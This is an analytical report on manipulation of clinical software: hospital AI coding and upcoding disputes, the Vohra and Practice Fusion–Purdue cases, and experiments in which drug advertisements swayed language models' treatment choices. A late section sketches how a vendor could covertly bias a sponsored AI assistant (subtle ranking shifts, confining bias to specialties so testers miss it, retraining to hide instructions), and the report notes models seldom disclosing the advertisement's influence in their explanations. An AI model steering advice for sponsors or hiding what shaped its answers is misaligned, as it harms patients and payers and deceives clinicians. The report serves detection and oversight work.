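By this method, coding intensity accounted for about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. The complex share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the rest. Wennberg and colleagues think this pattern points to changes in coding practice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they chose the first group for its fast growth, and some hospitals will always have grown fastest. Still, that group began below the others and finished above them, so it did more than catch up.

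The share of complex cases could also rise because hospitals treated more simple cases in outpatient care. Births are a better test, since almost all still take place in hospital. For maternity stays, Wennberg and colleagues compared diagnoses of acute posthemorrhagic anemia with blood transfusions, which claims data record reliably.

| Maternity stays | Anemia diagnosis, spring 2022 | Anemia diagnosis, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
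|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Severe bleeding clearly did not become three times as common at the first group of hospitals, but it is less clear whether the added diagnoses were wrong. Even the other hospitals gave only about one transfusion for every seven women with the diagnosis, since milder anemia is usually treated with iron. The first group also started at half the others' rate of diagnosis. If the other hospitals were coding correctly, the first group had been missing cases, and about half of its increase closed that gap while the rest raised its rate well above theirs.

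One plan also audited charts. It picked a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers, where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anemia. This is the study's best evidence that hospitals billed for diagnoses patients did not have, because the audit compared codes with patients' records. But the auditor was an insurer that pays the bills, and Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts or say which criteria the plan used. We can also infer little about ordinary hospitals from such an extreme outlier.

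The link to AI is weaker still, because the claims don't record whether a hospital used a coding tool. Wennberg and colleagues rely instead on timing, press releases about new deployments, and surveys. In one late-2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems, only 45 percent were testing or fully using autonomous coding. Complexity had also been rising for years. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found coding became more severe in 2012–2016 although patients were no sicker, and a federal review that found the same upward trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Their method uses 2022–2023 as a fixed baseline, so any continuation of the old trend counts as new coding intensity.

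The anemia diagnoses cost an estimated $22 million over the study period. The much larger sums in the headlines come from Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, which estimates that $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied to" AI coding tools and that more aggressive coding added at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. The association started with hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI. At one of them, the complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in the state. The association then looked for hospitals nationwide with similar patterns. It did not publish how it converted these similarities into dollar amounts, and a hospital whose codes rose for some other reason could easily match the pattern.

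The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The web page links the outpatient sum only to "more aggressive coding practices". Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, links both sums to AI-enabled coding and adds them up to $2.3 billion. HFMA (2026), the trade association for healthcare finance staff, then wrote that AI coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending. Digital Health Insights was more careful, calling the link suggestive but not definitive.

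In September 2026 the association published a second estimate of $942 million in added costs for its own member companies from 2023 to 2025. This estimate is separate from the March figure, which was national and included outpatient care. About 70 percent of the $942 million, or $650 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved a stay into a higher-paying category, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association argued that AI tools are particularly good at finding such diagnoses because a single laboratory value can be enough to suggest one. It again found no matching change in treatment. Spread over everyone the Blue Cross companies insure, $942 million is less than $10 a person for the whole period.

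Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one hospital would diverge from a similar hospital with similar patients. She allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-enabled upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The divergence could also be innocent, since a hospital that buys a tool and begins to record what it used to miss will diverge from its neighbor too.

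### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association said the September analysis "lacks the context" needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. The association had made a fuller case a month earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), arguing that patients are older and sicker, that simple cases have moved to outpatient care, and that coding guidelines have changed. It added that people still check the codes and that hospitals are legally required to get them right.

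The association cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. It calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, and the codes determine those weights. Heavier coding would raise the index even if patients were no sicker, so the increase can't settle this dispute.

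The move to outpatient care is a more serious objection to the general Blue Cross figures, for the reason already given, but none of the association's explanations fits the maternity results well. Aging has little to do with births, and a new guideline would have affected neighboring hospitals too.

Software vendors argue instead that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider expert cited by HFMA also attributes the rise to better documentation. A health plan participant at PHTI's workshop gave this view some support, saying that the population is sicker and that "AI is helping us capture more of it". The participant worried that costs would explode unless prices came down.

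Axios reported that plans and providers in the PHTI group agreed that coding intensity had risen. They disagree about how many of the additional codes are accurate. Claims data can't settle this because claims include the code but not the patient's chart. Checking accuracy requires a reviewer to read the charts, preferably without knowing which conclusion pays more.

Everyone who has published an estimate so far has a financial stake in the matter. Blue Cross companies pay the bills in question, hospitals collect the payments, and vendors sell the tools. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth Group projects AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, while the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, partly by automating its billing. The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of exploiting their own opposing interests in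 the same chart, but that has no bearing on whether the hospitals' codes are right.

### A record system with one option

In November 2025, Vohra Wound Physicians, which sends doctors to treat wounds in nursing homes, settled a case in which the alleged manipulation was in the software itself. One common treatment is debridement, the removal of dead tissue. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement, in which the doctor cuts tissue away, than for simpler methods.

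The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025) describes a record system that Vohra built for its own doctors. Until April 2023 its menu had a single entry, "debridement", and the software billed every procedure under that entry as the most expensive surgical kind. It also inserted ready-made sentences into the notes, such as that the doctor had worked "with clean surgical technique". In its training materials, Vohra left out Medicare's payment rules and assured doctors that the software would handle the coding. A doctor could therefore record a minor procedure truthfully and unknowingly cause a false bill.

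The software allegedly influenced treatment as well. If a doctor recorded any dead tissue in a wound, the system would not let them finish the record without a debridement unless one of a few narrow exceptions applied. Doctors who used the exceptions too often had to retrain, according to passages of the complaint quoted in Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025). Managers also set targets for the number of procedures, rewarded doctors who met them and threatened those who didn't.

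Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million, according to the Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. They also accepted five years of oversight, during which an independent organization will review the company's billing claims and software. No court has found the company liable for what the government alleged.

The complaint helps with two terms of the gain test. Medicare generally pays such claims without looking at the medical record, so the chance of detection is already low. The ready-made text would have lowered it further, because an auditor who asked for the record would have found a note supporting the bill.

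The False Claims Act allows triple damages plus at least $13,946 per false claim. The government alleged that Vohra submitted thousands of false claims, and 5,000 would carry nearly $70 million in minimum penalties before damages. Vohra settled for less than that. Its owner took more than $300 million out of the business between 2019 and 2023, though nobody has shown how much of it came from the disputed billing. What defendants actually pay is therefore a better estimate of the penalty than the legal maximum, which would overstate how well providers are deterred.

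Vohra's system followed fixed rules, and the complaint doesn't describe it as AI. In her Physicians Practice article, the lawyer Rachel Rose argues that manipulating the algorithms behind AI tools could lead to the same liability. Manipulation of an AI tool might be harder to prove. Investigators can see what is missing from a menu with one option, but a model tuned to favor expensive codes would still offer every option and only change their ranking, so investigators would have to compare its suggestions across many patients.

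### Where manipulation begins

Steering can be lawful, so a hospital that chooses a coding tool because it raises revenue is already steering. But calling every such purchase manipulation would be odd. The man with diabetes did discuss his blood pressure, and the Level 4 bill describes his visit better than a Level 3 bill would have. If insurers now pay too much for visits like his, the problem is pricing, and participants at the PHTI workshop generally supported adjusting prices to address it.

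A workable test for manipulation is whether a clinician who knows the patient's chart, but not what the code pays, would approve the code. A hospital fails this test if it loosens its anemia threshold until the tool suggests the diagnosis for women who don't meet clinical criteria, even though a doctor accepts each suggestion. The alleged Vohra design is a clearer case because the doctor could not choose the accurate entry.

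A tool that looks only for missing diagnoses is harder to classify. Each code it adds would pass the review, yet the hospital's bills as a whole become less accurate because the unsupported diagnoses stay on them. It seems right to call this lawful steering and keep it in the threat model, because its effect on payments can be as large as that of a fraudulent setting and a defense designed to catch false codes will miss it.

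Liability also depends on what the provider knew. Under the False Claims Act, a provider "knowingly" submits a false claim if it acts in reckless disregard of the truth, and the government needn't prove an intent to defraud. A hospital that installs a faulty tool has made a mistake, but it would have difficulty blaming the software if its own auditors reported that four out of five suggested anemia diagnoses failed clinical criteria and it left the setting alone because revenue was up.

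The outlier in the Blue Cross audit may or may not be such a hospital. The audit found unsupported diagnoses, but the published account doesn't establish whether a tool suggested them or, if one did, what threshold it used and who set that threshold. That information would be in the tool's configuration and its record of suggestions, which the hospital and its vendor control.

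## Software vendors paid by drug makers

Prosecutors obtained this kind of inside evidence about one software vendor, Practice Fusion. The company took money from the opioid maker Purdue Pharma to build an alert meant to raise sales of Purdue's drugs. It admitted the main facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which quotes its emails, slides and contract at length. The alert followed fixed rules, and the court papers don't describe it as AI, but this is the best-documented case of anyone manipulating clinical software that doctors were using.

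### Free software that needed revenue

Practice Fusion gave its medical records software to doctors for free. Tens of thousands of providers used it during millions of visits a month. The company made its money from advertising and sponsored alerts, messages that appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest a test, assessment or treatment. Merck paid for alerts that told doctors when a patient was due for vaccines, according to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. Sponsored alerts were legal if they followed established medical guidelines.

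Purdue sold extended-release opioids, including its leading product, OxyContin. These drugs are released over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release opioids. OxyContin's label reserved it for patients with severe, constant pain for whom other treatments were inadequate.

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in fall 2013. Early on, they considered but dropped a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, based partly on any history of substance abuse. In March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesperson told colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling because doctors had become wary of high doses. Practice Fusion then marketed its software to Purdue as a way to counteract the decline.

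Eight days after that email, Practice Fusion's staff presented the idea at Purdue's headquarters. In their slides, they based the alert on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release products. The objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less profitable for Purdue. One employee had already warned a salesperson by email in April 2014 that sponsored influence on clinical decisions, unlike a banner advertisement, had "legal implications".

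### What the companies expected to earn

In April 2015, Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, or about $3,000 to $4,100 per patient. It put the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost, which implies a price well above $1 million. Purdue eventually paid $959,700, so the same revenue would have been roughly 9 to 12 times what it paid.

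Practice Fusion understood that it was unlawful to sell an alert based on expected drug sales. Its staff left the sales forecast out of the written proposal and planned to explain it in person. "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," the account's manager wrote. They also added a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. One executive wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study" while adding commercial money to the funding, and mentioned the company's "urgency" to generate revenue. After a second presentation, in September 2015, an employee observed that Purdue's product managers had no interest in the study and that "for them, this was all about marketing."

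Purdue's own forecast appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal charges against Practice Fusion, which allege more than the company admitted. Purdue expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and a return of 2 to 1 on about $1 million. A later calculation lowered the return to 1.31 to 1. At 2 to 1, each patient who switched would be worth about $90 to Purdue, less than a thirtieth of Practice Fusion's figure. Neither forecast is a reliable guide to what the alert earned, but both put the revenue above the price. Purdue's three brands split the cost equally from their marketing budgets.

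The substitution test helps explain why Purdue chose this route. Purdue could lawfully have bought banner advertisements in the same software, but doctors would have recognized those as advertising. The alert looked like neutral medical advice. According to the charges, Purdue's marketing staff liked that the alert would in essence put the company in the exam room.

### Three alerts and a menu

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The contract said the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage any specific Purdue product. Yet notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" in capitals. Purdue's marketing staff also proposed changes to the design.

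The program went live on July 6, 2016, with three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or higher at least twice in the previous three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how severe the pain is and how it affects the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or higher twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, the third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

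The menu listed ten options in alphabetical order, including biofeedback, physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and surgery. One entry read "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be mentioned.

Doctors could choose any of these options, whereas Vohra's menu allegedly offered only one. Practice Fusion's alert influenced doctors by repeatedly prompting them about pain and by listing extended-release opioids alongside acetaminophen, without stating when the opioids are appropriate. A patient who came in with a sprained ankle in May and a toothache in July could trigger the menu, although neither problem is the severe, constant pain described on the opioids' label.

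On March 15, 2016, almost four months before the launch, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended that doctors prefer other treatments and, if they did use opioids, start with immediate-release drugs and prescribe the lowest effective dose. Staff working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but used none of its recommendations. They took most of the menu from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids at Purdue's request. That article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It also listed extended-release opioids as a risk factor for overdose or addiction and recommended ways to screen patients, which the companies left out.

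The charges quote concerns that a Purdue physician listed during the design work, including "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". An alphabetical menu avoids that appearance.

In *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises health software companies, argued that prosecutors had discounted the medical research the companies cited and relied on studies that suited the charges. The emails establish the commercial purpose whichever guideline was right, so this objection matters less here. It would be serious in a closer case, since guidelines can conflict and a vendor may have honest reasons to prefer one.

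### What is known about the effect

The program produced about 230 million alerts, or around seven million a month, before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. Purdue paid less than half a cent per alert. In the first five months, the alerts reached 7.5 million patients and 97,000 providers.

Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors inferred from this difference in the charges that the program caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The inference is weak, because two of the three alerts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain. A doctor who treats many such patients would receive more alerts than a pediatrician and would prescribe more opioids even if the alerts had no effect.

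A convincing test would switch the alerts off for a random group of doctors and compare how prescribing changed in each group after the launch. A Purdue planning document from October 2016 mentions a test group and a control group. The charges don't describe how the companies chose the groups, so the comparison could be anything from a randomized experiment to a contrast between very different kinds of practice.

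In December 2016, Practice Fusion reported early results to Purdue, describing a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch. This doesn't establish an effect either, since there was no comparison with doctors outside the program, and the extended-release share can grow simply because immediate-release prescriptions fall. The same presentation showed that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment in the analysis, though doctors may have given these drugs to the patients who were hardest to treat. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program because it had not had a proper legal review, but the alerts ran for more than two more years.

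The companies later presented a poster that seemed to show the opposite. The share of care plans that mentioned opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent. But doctors who received the alerts were completing thousands more care plans a month than doctors who did not. If the total number of plans grew by more than about 64 percent, the number that mentioned opioids rose even though their share fell. The poster also had no data on what doctors prescribed, only on what they wrote in care plans.

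The alerts may have earned back what Purdue paid for them even if their effect was too small for any of these comparisons to detect. At Practice Fusion's estimate of revenue per patient, Purdue needed only 240 to 320 extra patients to recover its payment, or at most about one in 24,000 of the patients the alerts had reached by the end of November 2016. At Purdue's more cautious estimate of $90 per patient, it needed about 11,000, or one in 700. No doctor would notice either change in her own prescribing.

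### The settlement and the alleged breach

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This was the first criminal case against a medical records vendor. The company settled the criminal charges by paying a $25.4 million fine and forfeiting the $959,700 it had received from Purdue. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the terms of the agreement.

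The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, most of which Practice Fusion did not admit. Some concerned false statements that the company allegedly made to get its software certified, and others concerned thirteen more alerts sponsored by drug companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* dates the fourteen arrangements, including Purdue's, from November 2013 to August 2017. In it, the government alleges that sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and in some cases drafted the wording. In at least one case, Practice Fusion's legal department noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard". If the allegations are right, the Purdue alert was one example of a standard product that Practice Fusion sold to many customers, and a threat model should treat sponsorship as a possible line of business for any vendor that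 gives its software away.

The written terms for future alerts were strict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organization for three years. The organization had to approve every sponsored alert before release and use medical experts with no ties to the sponsor to make sure that each alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". The department's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required the company to keep every version of its code that it relied on in government testing or certification, and allowed penalties of $15,000 for each day of noncompliance.

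In August 2021 prosecutors notified Practice Fusion that it might have broken the agreement. They alleged that it had not given its first overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of the overseer's expenses, and had not found a replacement when the overseer resigned. The company denied the allegations and admitted no breach, but agreed to pay $200,000 and to extend the agreement by eleven weeks (U.S. Department of Justice, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, 2022). The payment equals about 13 days of the daily penalty. The dispute also shows that the overseer relied on the company it was inspecting for both documents and fees, which is a weakness in the arrangement.

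### Whether the penalties could deter a vendor

Prosecutors discovered Practice Fusion's alert almost by chance. In 2014 the widower of Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, sued her doctor for failing to diagnose a brain hemorrhage. The doctor's clinic had federal liability protection, so a federal attorney defended it. He discovered that the doctor had ordered a brain scan, and he suspected that the clinic's records software, made by eClinicalWorks, had failed to pass the order on. His office then investigated other records companies, eventually including Practice Fusion, whose software had played no part in Monachelli's death. Prosecutors told Seven Days that they might never have discovered the opioid scheme without the widower's lawsuit.

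According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling. It began to cooperate only in 2019, when prosecutors were ready to bring charges.

The gain test gives the chance of detection above which the deal would have been unprofitable for Practice Fusion. The company received $0.96 million and lost $26.4 million in the fine and forfeiture. If only those penalties count, the threshold is 0.96 ÷ 26.4, or about 3.6 percent. If the full $145 million counts, the threshold drops to 0.7 percent, but that sum also covers the thirteen other alerts and the certification claims, so the income from those should then count as a gain too. The right threshold for the Purdue deal is probably between these figures.

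Nobody was routinely checking sponsored alerts for drug makers' influence, so the chance of detection may not have exceeded even 3.6 percent. Once investigators were investigating Practice Fusion, they could pursue all fourteen arrangements, so a vendor that already sells thirteen such alerts adds little to its risk of discovery by selling another.

Purdue stood to gain much more than Practice Fusion did. On the lower of Practice Fusion's revenue forecasts, Purdue would have gained $7.5 million after paying for the alert, before the costs of making and selling the drugs. A $26.4 million penalty would deter a company from seeking that gain only if the chance of detection exceeded 28 percent. Purdue's actual penalty for this scheme can't be separated from its penalties for other conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* announced a $3.5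 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture in November 2020, but those sums also covered payments to two doctors and years of misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration.

The people who arrange a deal may not bear the penalty either. Practice Fusion's previous owners sold it to the software company Allscripts for $100 million in 2018, before the $145 million settlement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. Steven Mack, a former Practice Fusion sales executive, was the first person prosecutors charged in the investigation. He admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop and faced up to 18 months in prison under his plea agreement. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, community service and a $20,000 fine, according to HHS-OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And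 $20,000 Fine For Attempting To Obstruct* (2024).

Other cases against records vendors are less relevant to this threat. The same Vermont office reached settlements of $155 million with eClinicalWorks in 2017 and $57 million with Greenway Health in 2019. Crowell & Moring's lawyers say the earlier cases were mainly about technical failings and certification, and contrast Practice Fusion's ties to drug makers with vendors' ties to providers. A vendor that pays a clinic to promote its software breaks the same kickback law, but the payment gives it no reason to change what the software recommends. Practice Fusion's agreement required it to report any evidence of kickbacks at other records vendors, which suggests that prosecutors thought there might be other cases.

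### The same scheme with a language model

Suppose Practice Fusion had given doctors an assistant built on a language model, and Purdue had paid to influence its answers. The software would no longer have its most incriminating part, the fixed menu. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so Purdue's influence might only lead it to mention extended-release opioids slightly earlier or slightly more often. Investigators would have to compare many answers to detect this, as they would with a coding tool tuned to favor expensive codes.

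Leaving out a guideline would also be harder to spot. If an investigator asked the assistant about the CDC's recommendations, it could recite them correctly and still fail to mention them when a doctor asked how to treat a patient's back pain. The vendor could also limit the influence to certain specialties or kinds of patient, so a tester who posed as a doctor in another specialty or asked about another kind of patient would get unbiased answers.

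How easily investigators could prove intent would depend on how the vendor made the change. A standing instruction to favor a drug would be stronger evidence than an alphabetical menu, because the vendor would have written down its purpose, and a user might even get the assistant to reveal the instruction. Retraining the model on answers that favor the sponsor's products would leave no such instruction in the finished system, though the training examples would still exist unless an employee deleted them.

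Testing would be easier in one respect, because investigators could give the assistant the same invented patient thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and count how often it recommended each drug. This would measure the assistant's behavior directly and avoid a problem with the Practice Fusion data, where doctors who received the alerts also had more patients in pain. But investigators would need the exact version that doctors used, including its instructions, and vendors may replace their models every few months. A duty to keep old versions would have to cover every model and its instructions, whereas Practice Fusion's duty covered only code used in government testing and certification.

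The business side of the scheme would be about as hard to hide as before. Someone would still have to pitch the idea, forecast the sales and agree on a price. The sponsor would also want proof that its payments were increasing prescriptions, so the vendor would have to measure and report the effect, as Practice Fusion did in slides from December 2016.

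## Drug makers' influence through advertisements and published evidence

Purdue needed a contract with Practice Fusion and a vendor willing to change its product, and the emails about both later helped prosecutors. A drug maker can influence the same prescriptions without such a deal by buying advertisements, paying for research, or publishing web pages that chatbots draw on. Most of this is lawful. Drug makers used most of these methods on doctors for decades before AI, so researchers have had time to measure how well they work on people.

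### Sponsored studies, ghostwriters and free meals

The standard estimate of sponsorship bias comes from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared industry-funded drug and device studies with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favorable results 27 percent more often and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. If half of the other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would.

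This gap doesn't prove that sponsors distorted anything, since companies may mostly pay to test drugs they already expect to work. Sponsored trials also did no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment).

A sponsor can follow all the rules of a good trial and still choose a weak competitor, a convenient dose or a flattering measure of success. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90 percent of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, lists three results that can't all be right.

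Some drug makers have also paid to have journal articles written for them. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) analyzed internal documents from lawsuits over Prempro, a hormone treatment for menopause. Its maker, Wyeth, hired a firm called DesignWrite to draft articles, which academics then signed as authors. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for an article reporting a clinical trial and $20,000 for a review article. The articles played down the risk of breast cancer and promoted unproven benefits, such as preventing dementia. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness for the women suing Wyeth, but the prices and drafts come from the companies' own files. The $959,700 that Purdue paid Practice Fusion would have bought about 48 review articles at DesignWrite's rate.

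Small gifts are also associated with more prescribing. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, linked federal records of company payments with the prescriptions of about 280,000 doctors. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting the cholesterol drug Crestor had 18 percent higher odds of prescribing it over its competitors. For the antidepressant Pristiq, the odds were more than twice as high.

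Payments and prescribing may be correlated because sales representatives buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) addressed this problem by following the same doctors over time. Their prescribing of a drug rose in the months after a payment from its maker, and before the payment it had not been rising faster than other doctors' prescribing. This is much better evidence than the correlation alone that payments change behavior. The study also found that paid doctors moved to slightly less effective drugs, though the difference was probably too small to matter to patients.

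Advertisements aimed at patients affect at least what people say they intend to do. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022), in *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, studied 2,874 people at risk of heart disease. Those who watched five minutes of drug advertisements were more likely than those who watched advertisements for other products to say they intended to do things like switch medications. The two groups' intentions about diet and exercise did not differ significantly.

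### An advertisement placed before the question

In November 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published an experiment that tested whether drug advertisements also work on AI models. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, a model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Each case was presented with the same patient and choices, either alone or directly after a real advertisement for one of the drugs, clearly labeled as paid. The advertisement described the drug but contained no instruction to recommend it.

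*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an analysis of 258,559 responses. The models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent of the time with it.

The average hides large differences between companies, which Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a Swiss physician's account of the paper, sets out.

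| Models | Increase in choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google's three Gemini models | more than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 points |
| Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models in the test | no clear effect |

All the models were versions from February 2026, so the companies' ranking may already have changed. The Claude result still matters because it suggests that a model can receive an advertisement without following it.

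In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 percent. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. This is probably because a model often gives the same answer every time it gets the same question. If it slightly favors one of two suitable drugs, it may pick that drug in every run, and a small influence can then switch every answer to the other drug.

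Asking the models for their reasons did not reliably reveal the advertisement's influence. They mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9 percent of their free-text explanations, ranging from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 percent for other answers. This difference is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because anyone defending a drug will mention advantages that an advertisement also lists. The models' stated confidence did not change.

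Omar's experiment may not reflect how real products work. Each conversation contained one question and one advertisement, and the researchers put the advertisement into the text that the model received. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes advertisements that don't change a system's answer from "generative" ones, where the system produces its answer from both the user's question and the sponsor's material. The experiment is informative about products that use the generative kind. An advertisement that a website only displays next to the answer can't affect the model in this way, though it can still affect the reader.

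OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it intended to bring advertising to ChatGPT, so the design of chatbots that carry advertising is now a practical question. To find out how a finished product behaves, a tester would have to use the version its customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from chatbots, makes this argument about product recommendations. Shoppers don't normally use the APIs that programmers use, so the researchers collected answers to 117 real questions from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as well as from the APIs.

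Omar and colleagues also found no clear increase in recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations from one acceptable drug to another. The team did not study whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

### Why nobody would notice

A shift between acceptable options is less dangerous to the patient than a wrong answer, but it is much harder to detect. Suppose a doctor asks which of four suitable drugs to give a man with heart failure, and the assistant recommends the advertised one. The drug fits the guidelines and the explanation is sound, so a second doctor checking any single answer like this would find nothing wrong. In the anemia cases, by contrast, a reviewer with the chart could see that the patient didn't meet the criteria for the diagnosis.

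Detecting the advertisement's influence requires comparing many answers given with it to many given without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 47.6 percent, a tester would need about 240 answers of each kind. A doctor who uses the assistant sees only one kind, and her questions all concern different patients. The researchers recommend that developers and health systems test the same cases with and without promotional content.

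The harm may be mainly financial. In a hypothetical case where two drugs work equally well but the advertised one costs $400 more a month, the insurer or the patient pays an extra $4,800 a year whenever the advertised drug is chosen. An assistant that favored that drug would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only medical errors.

### A free assistant paid for by advertising

OpenEvidence is an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. American clinicians use it for free, and advertisers pay for it. Patel, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of its users in *JAMA* in October 2026. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the assistant about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study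 Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

These are the kind of questions whose answers a drug maker would most like to influence. A third of physicians' questions concerned treatment, while about 14 percent concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35 to 88 percent fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. An emergency doctor who asks about heart failure drugs twice a month probably wouldn't notice that an assistant kept favoring one of them, though a heart specialist might.

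The study describes only use and did not measure whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the company, as Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out.

Advertisers have paid high prices to reach this audience. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimated OpenEvidence's annualized revenue at $50 million in June 2025, up from $7.9 million six months earlier. It estimated that advertisers paid $70 to $150 per thousand displays of an advertisement, compared with $5 to $15 on a typical social network. At $150, each display costs 15 cents. If a new patient is worth $3,000 to the drug maker, the low end of what Practice Fusion forecast for Purdue, the advertiser breaks even when one display in 20,000 produces a patient. These sums are also small for the industry, which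 has spent more than $1 billion a month on advertising in recent years, according to KFF Health News.

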